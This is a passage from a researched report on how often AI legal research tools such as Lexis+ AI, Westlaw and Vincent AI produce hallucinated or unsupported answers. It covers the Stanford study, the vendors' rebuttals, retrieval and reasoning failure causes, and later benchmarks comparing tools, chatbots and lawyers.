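After the study came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they added it within about a week. Westlaw gave accurate answers about twice as often as Practical Law, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) concluded that the product "did not fare well". The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as "more than 34%", slightly above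 the 33% in the paper. While adding Westlaw, the researchers also rechecked every answer they had graded as hallucinated and got nearly identical results.

### The companies' own figures

LexisNexis advertised in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product had given accurate answers more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters' product. That was true of Thomson Reuters' Practical Law, but Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters product it competes with more closely.

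Pfeifer also told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted LexisNexis, that they had used a wider definition of hallucination than others do, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He did not say what that rate was.

Dahn wrote that Thomson Reuters' internal tests showed an accuracy rate of "approximately 90%" for the Westlaw tool (Thomson Reuters). The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford results were worse because the researchers had used kinds of questions that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

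Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares Thomson Reuters' 90% accuracy figure with Stanford's 42%. This exaggerates the disagreement, because Stanford's figure excludes incomplete answers as well as false ones. If 90% accuracy means that about one answer in ten contained an error, that error rate should be compared with Stanford's 33% hallucination rate.

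That is still a threefold difference, and the paper's detailed counts can be used to check Dahn's explanation. The false-premise and factual recall questions are the least like ordinary research. Without them, Westlaw's hallucination rate rises to 37% (56 of 150). Nine types of general and jurisdictional question remain, and Westlaw's lowest rate on any of them was 25%, so no mixture of the nine would bring the total down to 10%. Each type has only 10 to 30 questions, though, so the individual rates are uncertain. Two of the nine also look unusual, because they ask how one case treated another or begin with an irrelevant passage. Without these as well, the rate is 40% (48 of 120).

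The difference must therefore have another cause. Customers may ask easier questions of the same types, or Thomson Reuters' graders may have been more lenient, for instance by accepting a correct answer with a bad reference. Both seem likely, but Dahn's post does not include the questions, answers or grading rules, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The Stanford team released a random half of its questions, with the tools' answers and its grades, and kept the other half for future tests. The researchers call companies' own benchmarks a step in the right direction but "far from adequate", and argue for testing by an independent body, as a US standards agency does for facial recognition. They write that claims of hallucination-free legal AI are "at best, ungrounded" until companies provide hard evidence.

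### How much harm do the errors do?

In August 2024, Dahn shifted the argument from how often errors occur to how much they matter (Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*). By then, customers had asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions. Dahn described three kinds of error, and preferred that word to "hallucinations" because he thought people often took the latter to mean only fabrications.

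One kind of error is a correct answer with a reference that does not support it. Another is a correct answer that includes a false statement, such as a paragraph that contradicts the rest. Dahn considered both low-risk because a lawyer who reads the cited cases will notice them. He agreed that entirely wrong answers were more dangerous, since a lawyer cannot always find the mistake by checking the cited sources, but said that these were "quite rare" in the company's tests.

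Magesh and colleagues think a real case cited for the wrong point is potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot.

Who is right depends largely on whether lawyers read the sources. Dahn reports that most of the lawyers the company asked before launch said they would always check. Such assurances are weak evidence, and some lawyers do not check. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel (LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026)). The brief cited real authorities, and the lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

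Dahn reasonably objected that the Stanford rates count a minor slip and a completely wrong answer equally, so they can't settle the question either. But in contrast to the claims made in 2023, he also conceded that it would be "quite some time" before answers were free of errors, and that lawyers would need to check every answer even at an error rate of 1%.

### Limits of the test

Because the questions were deliberately difficult, the rates don't apply to everyday use. That matters less for testing companies' claims that their products avoid hallucinations, which was the aim of Magesh and colleagues. Such a claim is wrong if the product hallucinates on a sixth of hard but realistic questions, however well it does on easy ones. The comparison between tools is also more reliable than the rates themselves, since all the tools faced the same questions.

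The test covered three products from two companies. Access to competing tools, such as Harvey and Vincent AI, was even more restricted than access to these three. The test also covered only questions and answers, not longer work such as drafting a legal memorandum.

The researchers collected the answers over about two months, while the products were changing. They noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses shifted during the study but could not tell whether LexisNexis had altered its software or a supplier had updated the underlying model. The tools might also have answered the same question differently on another try.

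LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the first. Pfeifer said it dealt with many of the problems they had found, but the study did not test it. The company released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters followed in August 2025 with CoCounsel Legal, whose Deep Research feature draws on Westlaw. According to Legal Support Network's *Thomson Reuters Reshapes the Future of Law with Agentic-Powered CoCounsel Legal*, the feature lets lawyers delegate whole tasks instead of writing one prompt at a time.

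The underlying models have changed too. GPT-4 is several generations old, and in August 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) launched its own language model, Thomson, for legal, tax and regulatory work. By October, CoCounsel Legal was adding material from more than 100 countries and territories, according to Neilson (2026) in *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place*. The Stanford paper's 17% and 33% describe Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research as they were in the spring of 2024. The paper appeared in a journal in April 2025, and people still quote these figures as if they described current products.

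## Why do tools that search real legal documents still get the law wrong?

A model that searches real documents doesn't have to recall a case's name and page number. But it still has to find the right case, check whether a later court overruled it, and work out what the judges decided, so its answer can be wrong even if every case it cites exists.

### Following one question through the system

One bar exam question in the Stanford test is whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. A motion to dismiss is a request for the judge to end a suit at an early stage. The answer to the exam question depends on negligence law, not on the general procedure for these motions.

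A RAG system begins by turning the question into a search query. If it uses the question as typed, a question about a motion to dismiss will produce a query containing that phrase, which appears in every kind of lawsuit. Ask Practical Law AI found material on such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would identify the legal issue before searching, and Magesh and colleagues think the tool probably did not.

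The system then runs the search. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Many newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for the query and for every stored passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search can match "plane" with "aircraft".

Legal questions are hard for both methods because they often share few words with the text that answers them. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap at 0.07 for bar exam questions and 0.09 for questions on housing statutes, compared with about 0.26 for two widely used sets of general questions.

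A search can also return a passage that is similar in subject but legally useless. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested searches of Canadian case law with a question about an ex-partner who kept coming into the user's house, even after the police had been involved. Two systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's home without permission. Both situations involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but in the murder case it was the police who entered. In the plane crash example, a close match might come from another state or from an overruled decision, because overruling a decision doesn't change how well its text matches the query.

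Most systems split documents into passages in advance and give the model only the few that rank highest. The model may get a paragraph on the airline's duty of care without the one that names the state whose law applies, or without the exception two pages later. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements split into passages of 500 characters. More than 95% of the passages retrieved were from the wrong agreement. This is an extreme case, since such contracts are nearly identical apart from names and dates, but court opinions repeat standard wording too.

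The model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. It has to distinguish what the court decided from what the parties argued, and a binding decision from one that is merely similar. It can also rely on its training instead of the passages. If a retrieved passage states a special rule for airlines, but the model learned from far more text about the general rule, it may state the general rule.

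Finally, the answer needs citations. The model can write them while writing the answer, or the system can attach them to finished sentences. Either way, a link may lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence.

### What caused the errors in the Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had found, and assigned likely causes:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
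|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval (the search missed the most relevant sources) | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error (the model misread or misapplied the text) | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. They add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. If a search returns a decision from the wrong state and the model also misstates its holding, the answer counts in more than one row. Sycophancy, the only other cause listed, was rare.

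Westlaw gave about twice as many hallucinated answers as Lexis+ AI, 66 compared with 34. Poor retrieval contributed to similar numbers of these, roughly 13 from Westlaw and 16 from Lexis+ AI, so the top row doesn't show that Lexis+ AI had the worse search. Reasoning errors contributed to about 40 from Westlaw and 10 from Lexis+ AI. Most of the gap between the two tools therefore seems to have come from errors made after the search, though the length of Westlaw's answers may also have contributed.

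These causes are inferences, because the tools list the documents they found but don't show which passages the model received. When Magesh and colleagues asked about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the Tax Court. Without the system's internal records, no one can tell whether the excerpt left out the information that would have shown the case was irrelevant, or whether the model received that information and failed to use it.

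### Three wrong answers

When asked about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI listed *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 order from a federal trial court in Virginia, as one of his notable opinions. The error probably began with a bad search. The plaintiff was William Luther, and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words. Magesh and colleagues think this made it look similar to the query. Unless its designers set a minimum score, a similarity search can always return the nearest passage, however poor the match.

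The model's next sentence implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, which contradicted the claim about Wilgarten and was also wrong. Judge Brinkema wrote it, and Ellis had made an earlier decision in the dispute. The order was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it.

Westlaw's tool cited a relevant case, *Robers v. United States*, but stated the opposite of its holding. In 2014, the Supreme Court had to decide how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud owed the lenders. The law reduces the sum if the offender returns "any part" of the property taken. The tool's answer was that *Robers* established that a lender who receives the collateral, such as a house, has got back part of the loan. The Court had held that the property in question was the money the banks lost, not the collateral.

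Opinions often set out an argument before rejecting it, and that passage may closely match the question. A model that treats the passage as the court's view will report the reverse of the holding. It is not known whether this happened with *Robers*, but the tool did make this kind of mistake about *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game Second Life, when it presented the defendant's announcement about players' intellectual property as the court's ruling.

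The bankruptcy error comes closer to outright invention. Westlaw's tool stated that a paragraph of Bankruptcy Rule 4007 makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late complaint. The paragraph does not exist, although the rule does. The tool seems to have taken the claim from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that its search had found, and presented that court's interpretation as the text of the rule. The decision is probably out of date, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional.

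### Citations added after writing

Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They asked it about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related legal claims. The tool stated the rule correctly, with a citation, and then added an exception without one. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that point.

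The researchers suspect that the system wrote its statements first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a "red flag", Westlaw's warning that part of a decision is no longer good law. None of the answers they graded cited a red-flagged case, although some discussed one. If they are right, a filter meant to keep bad law out of answers left it in and removed the warning, which would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. Thomson Reuters had published too little about the design to confirm or rule this out.

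A model can also choose its citations after answering, without a separate program. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports evidence of it in Command R+, a large model built for RAG. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered a question and cited a passage. They then copied four words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

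On questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for about 13% of the statements tested. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better overall. The altered passage contained a few words of the answer, so the test shows that a model can cite a passage because its words match, but 13% is not the error rate for ordinary citations. Neither study covered legal tools.

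### From invented cases to misused ones

A model given real citations is less likely to invent one, but the case it cites may not support the claim it is cited for. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that access to real citations has changed the errors. Older systems invented citations, while systems with search tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete for the purpose.

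These errors are harder to spot because a lawyer has to do more than look the case up, and must also check that the holding supports the claim and still applies. Even a case that has not been overturned may state outdated law. Asked about abortion regulations, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that described that standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's own citator marked it with a positive symbol.

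A model given the right document can still miss that it overrules an earlier case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models from 2025 the full text of Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases they had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% of 236 items completely right and GPT-5 got 71%. Some wrong answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882. The opinions were long, with a median of about 17,600 words.

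### How much does better search help?

If the system fails to identify the legal issue, a language model can reason about the question before the search and add the result to the query. For the plane crash, this might add "negligence". Zheng and colleagues found that this method improved results on both of their question sets. Reuter and colleagues addressed the loss of context by putting a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, before every passage. This greatly reduced the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document, though many passages from non-disclosure agreements still came from the wrong contract. General summaries worked better than ones written to instructions from legal experts.

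Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, argue that search matters more than the choice of language model. They asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using every combination of three embedding models and two language models. The average share of correct answers ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the embedding model, but switching between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed it by less than two points. Better search also reduced the share of answers containing facts that were not in the retrieved passages, from 13% with the worst embedding model to 4% with the best.

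The best embedding model, Kanon 2, comes from the Butlers' own company, Isaacus. It did slightly worse than its general-purpose rivals in the Canadian test by Zhao and colleagues. The comparison of language models is also narrow, because it covers only two models of about equal strength.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared models of very different strength on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil law. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

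| Search method and language model | GDPR | Civil law |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| Embeddings, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Keywords, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% |

For civil law questions answered with keyword search, replacing Llama with GPT-5 made a larger difference than any change of search method, but for GDPR questions the search method mattered more. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, but even with GPT-5 and keyword search, half of the faulty GDPR answers contained two or more.

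No single search method seems to be best for legal documents. Keyword search did better than embeddings in three of these four comparisons, but it did far worse in the Canadian test, finding 19% of the relevant cases among its first ten results, compared with 46% for the best system. Questions about a statute may reuse more of its wording than questions about someone's personal troubles, which would help keyword search.

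Perfect search would still leave errors. Zhao and colleagues also gave three models passages only from the cases their legal experts had used. At least 20% of the claims in the answers had no support in those passages. The researchers examined 25 unsupported claims from the best model and judged 58% to be hallucinations, such as misapplied legal tests, and the rest to be reasonable context or conclusions. Across all their experiments, they estimate that 8% to 29% of claims were hallucinated. The models were fairly small or a generation old, so stronger ones may do better.

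### Systems that search repeatedly

AI agents can search again if the first results leave a gap. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions written by practising American lawyers. The models could search the web and CourtListener, open documents and search the material they had collected. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list, nine on average, and all its citations passed a check.

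| Model | Fully correct, no tools | Fully correct, with tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 20.8% | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 112 |

Tools helped every model, by 22.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 was fully correct on 42.9% of questions, but it did not necessarily hallucinate on the rest, because leaving out one required statute was enough to fail. A model that met each of nine requirements 91% of the time, independently, would be fully correct on only 43% of questions. Still, on 29.5% of questions, averaged across the models, the answer missed at least one of the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion.

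Models that searched more did not get better results. Kimi K2.6 made about four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and was fully correct about a third as often. One question concerned a Virginia haulage company that wanted to stop paying for leased trailers with broken refrigeration. Kimi made 174 tool calls and met every requirement, but failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one requirement. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database.

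Only 4.3% of answers failed solely because of a bad citation, but other failed answers may also have contained bad citations, so the total rate may be higher. The model got 20.4% of questions fully correct when it had to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, compared with 29.9% of other questions. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average. This result is somewhat at odds with *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, which argues that better embeddings and more rounds of searching cannot close the gap between finding similar text and finding applicable law. Agents that can look up later decisions seem to handle outdated law about as well as other problems, though they handle neither very well.

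Some developers build extra checks into the process. *Legal-DC* (2026) added a self-reflection step, in which the system reviews its own work, and its best version found 86% of the relevant material, up from 78%. *LawThinker* (2026) alternates between searching and explicit verification, and reports better results than earlier methods.

Other researchers train the agent itself. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) presents LegalSearch-R1, an agent trained to find the law in force at the relevant time. It averaged 55.9 points on seven tasks, compared with 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and 39.2 for the best competing research agent. Most of its lead over DeepSeek comes from reciting statutes, where access to a good statute database raised its score to 96.7, compared with DeepSeek's 63.3. On the other six tasks it was barely ahead, averaging about 49.1 to DeepSeek's 48.4.

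## What have later comparisons of legal tools, chatbots and lawyers found?

In the best-known comparison since the Stanford test, three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT all scored somewhat higher on research questions than a group of practising lawyers. The scores measured the quality of answers and did not include a hallucination rate. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Other researchers have counted hallucinations in law students' work. In 2026, a Stanford team tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI on questions about state statutes.

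### Two hundred questions from law firms

The comparison with lawyers comes from *VLAIR* (2025), a report by Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems. Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers and the sources they expected. One question was faulty, leaving 199.

Three of the four products came from young legal AI companies: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The fourth was the Team version of ChatGPT, which searches the web by default. The testers collected the answers in the first three weeks of July 2025. An American law firm provided lawyers with experience of client research. These lawyers had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

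The graders scored each answer on three criteria. Accuracy is whether the answer is right and complete. Authoritativeness is whether it cites relevant, valid sources, including the ones the law firms expected. Appropriateness is whether a lawyer could send it to a colleague or client as it stands. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) gives the average scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Three legal tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
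|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 71% |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Appropriateness | 10% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

The lawyers' weighted overall score was 69%, and the four products scored between 74% and 78%. Counsel Stack came first on every criterion, but differences of a few points between products could be due to chance. If a product's scores on individual questions were typically about 30 points above or below its average, the margin of error on 199 questions would be about four points, the same as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four products.

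The legal tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was better sources. Vals AI attributes this to the tools' access to legal databases, even though these contain mostly public material. ChatGPT had better sources in only one category, questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web while the legal tools often searched only their own collections.

### What an accuracy score of 80% means

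These scores don't show what share of answers contained errors, because the graders gave partial credit. An answer earned three points for accuracy if it was right with at most minor omissions, two if it also had small errors or gaps, one if the errors or gaps were serious, and none if it was wrong or missing. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* is therefore wrong to conclude from them that roughly one answer in five contains errors.

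Suppose one tool gets the full three points on 80 out of 100 questions but fails the other 20 completely and gets no points for them. A second tool gets three points on 40 questions and two on the other 60, where its answers contain small errors or gaps. Both tools score 80%.

Some of the zeros were for failures to answer rather than for false statements of law. Counsel Stack gave no response to four questions and Midpage to three because of technical faults. On other questions, the products replied that they could not find the right documents (eight times each for ChatGPT and Midpage, twice for Alexi). Some of these replies earned partial credit, especially those from ChatGPT, which would state that it could not find a judgment and then answer from memory. Magesh and colleagues would have graded a plain refusal as incomplete and left it out of the hallucination rate.

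The authoritativeness score doesn't separate invented cases from other faults either. An answer that cited some of the expected sources alongside erroneous ones could earn one point out of three, while an answer with no citations earned none. Answers with minor errors in a case's name, reporter, court or year could still get the top score. Lawyers deciding whether to trust a citation would want to know how many cases did not exist, but they can't work that out from the average scores.

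The lawyers also look better when judged by the distribution of their scores than by their average. They had fewer zeros than the products and lost most of their points on answers that were correct but brief. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations, because they relied on the statutory definition and one weak case and did not explain the exceptions. The products, which tend to write at length, scored 80% to 100% on that question. Someone mainly worried about completely wrong answers might therefore prefer the lawyers, although the technical faults caused a few of the products' zeros.

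Partial credit also helps explain why scores differ so much between two Vals AI tests. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy in July 2025, while the best model in the 2026 test by Drozdov and colleagues was fully correct on only 42.9% of questions. The 2026 test gave no partial credit and asked different questions, so the two percentages don't show whether models got worse.

### Where the tools fell behind

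The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten question types. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal, or claim triple damages, if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a real estate question, missed the right provisions, or both.

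Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than for questions about a single jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such multi-jurisdiction questions. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both types. Every participant had trouble with the one question that required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, Alexi summarised a secondary source without checking each state's law, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with poor sources.

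Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' average lead was nine points on the questions where they did better. These margins don't fit the overall scores, because over 199 questions they would put the products about 21 points ahead, and the actual lead was between five and nine. The company must have calculated the margins in some other way, so they don't reliably show how much better the tools were.

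The conditions may have favoured the products. Each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", which removed a common source of error. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* notes that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. But the products had to answer each question in one go, and the testers did not use features for particular kinds of research.

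Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that it did not cover research for court filings, which is "where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots. This omission seriously limits what the study can show about invented cases.

### The companies that stayed out

The study has no results for the large legal publishers' products, which most lawyers who use AI for research are likely to use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew its tool, Vincent AI, before publication. A vLex spokesperson told LawSites, a legal technology blog, that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

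Vals AI lets every company withdraw its product before the results come out. Companies can keep poor scores private, so the published scores probably make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading by outsiders makes it hard to favour a customer's answers, but it can't correct for unpublished results.

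An earlier study from the same company, published in February 2025, did include some of the bigger names. The company scored Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey's assistant and Oliver on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts (Vals AI). The study did not cover case-law research, which the company had moved to the later one. LexisNexis opted out of the February report, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

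### A trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people use these tools for legal work. They gave 127 second- and third-year students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments a junior lawyer might get, such as writing a persuasive letter, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

The students had Vincent AI for two assignments, OpenAI's o1-preview for two, and no AI for two. Vincent AI searches vLex's legal database and, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), ran on GPT-4o. The o1-preview model reasons at length before answering but had no legal database to search. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups, each of which used the tools in a different order. Every assignment therefore had some students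 using Vincent AI, some using o1-preview and some using no AI, so differences in difficulty between assignments should cancel out.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes the paper's hallucination counts. The last column below assumes that every student completed all six assignments, which would give 254 pieces of work per condition.

| Condition | Hallucinations | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
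| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

In the headline of its press release, vLex says that Vincent AI creates "even fewer" hallucinations than humans, a claim based on a difference of one. Schwarcz and colleagues more cautiously describe the two numbers as roughly the same.

Even the higher count for o1-preview could be due to chance. If hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and with no AI, 15 of them would still split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The corresponding figure for o1-preview and Vincent AI is about 6%. Both calculations treat the hallucinations as independent, and the evidence would be weaker still if several came from the same student. One would expect more hallucinations from a model without search, but these numbers are too small to settle whether o1-preview leads to more.

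The trial also can't isolate the effect of searching a database, because the two tools used different models and Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts. The counts cover only the work that students handed in. They miss any false cases that students noticed and deleted, so the tools may have produced many more hallucinations than the table shows. For a law firm, the count in handed-in work may be more useful, since it reflects the checking people actually do. The trial also counted errors by people working without AI, which most product tests don't do.

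Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools raised overall quality on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% for Vincent AI and about 10% to 28% for o1-preview. Both also saved time on five. The quality gains came mostly from clearer and better organised writing, along with deeper analysis for o1-preview. There was little sign that either tool made the work more accurate, except when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had been given.

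The trial's public entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists quality, time and productivity as outcomes, but not hallucination counts. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, and had planned for 153 students. The version since published in a journal reports 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now owns vLex.

### Three librarians and three questions

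In February 2025, three librarians from large law firms compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI at a meeting of the Southern California Association of Law Libraries. They asked each product three questions and judged the answers on six factors, including accuracy, depth and the sources cited (LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025)).

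All three products correctly gave the ten-day limit for seeking a certain kind of early appeal in federal court. Their answers differed on whether employees can sue under a California law, then about a year old, on leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue. Vincent AI's answer was that employees could sue, based on a regulation the others had missed and a reading of the statute that one librarian called "an arguable assumption". Mark Gediman, who presented this question, did not say which answer was right. He was impressed that Vincent AI had found the regulation, and warned that even the same product will give a slightly different answer each time.

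The third question was about the standard for appealing a decision on class certification in California, which determines whether a suit can go ahead on behalf of a whole group. All three products named the correct standard, but Lexis+ AI left out the rule that parties have to appeal immediately when a court refuses to certify a class. This omission could lead a client to lose the right to appeal, yet it would not count towards a hallucination rate because nothing in the answer was false.

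Three questions are too few to measure how often a product goes wrong, although vLex later cited the meeting as one of three studies showing that Vincent AI was ready for use. The exercise better illustrates how hard some answers are to grade. When experienced librarians can't say whether a product's answer is right, people building a benchmark have to leave the question out or accept somebody's judgment.

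Two other comparisons from 2025 included questions with false premises. Munir and colleagues compared Lexis+ AI with four general models and, LLRX reports, found that hallucinations multiplied in response to such questions. Guo and Souza Rodrigues tested how well tools find information in documents. When a user wrongly assumed that an obligation existed, most tools went along with it, and only specialised ones noticed the mistake.

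### Surveys of all 50 states

Vals AI had suggested that a tool designed for 50-state surveys would do much better than an ordinary prompt. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey option in Lexis+ AI's Protégé assistant. LexisNexis had advertised that a survey that once took weeks would now take minutes.

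The researchers, all at Stanford, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand over about six months. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and compared the results with those of the best standard RAG system from an earlier study.

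| Tool | Correct answers | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of the true "yes" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

These are poor results for the two commercial products. The paper's counts of errors imply that the Department's answer was "no" for roughly 60% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well as either of them. (The paper's own baseline, which always answers "yes", assumes an even split.)

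Westlaw wrongly reported that a provision existed 596 times, or on 36% of the questions. For example, it reported that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which allows the deduction. Lexis+ AI made this kind of mistake on only 6% of the questions, but it missed most of the provisions that existed. Those omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch than Westlaw's errors, which can be found by reading the cited statutes.

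Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. They asked 24 questions twice, once as part of a survey of all states and once in a request limited to three. Half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the shorter request. Westlaw answered "yes" to all 24 both times and was wrong on seven.

Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools. A customer would face the same limit, but Westlaw's result may understate what its underlying system can do.

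The Department's tables also contained mistakes. The researchers checked the 181 times STARA seemed to have reported a provision wrongly. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting these raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not fully correct the commercial products' scores, so the 92% is not comparable with those products' 58% and 64%. A smaller check on three question types suggests that most of Westlaw's errors were real, since only five of its 47 apparent false reports were correct. Full corrections could raise or lower the products' scores, because a product that had agreed with a mistake in the Department's tables would lose a point.

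### Which results can stand beside the Stanford figures?

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the Stanford study "old and outdated" and mocks people who still cite it against the vendors in 2026. The products and the vendors' claims about them have changed. LexisNexis, for example, has retitled its 2024 post to promise "trustworthy" linked citations instead of "hallucination-free" ones. But neither the article nor any of the tests above gives a newer hallucination rate for the same products.

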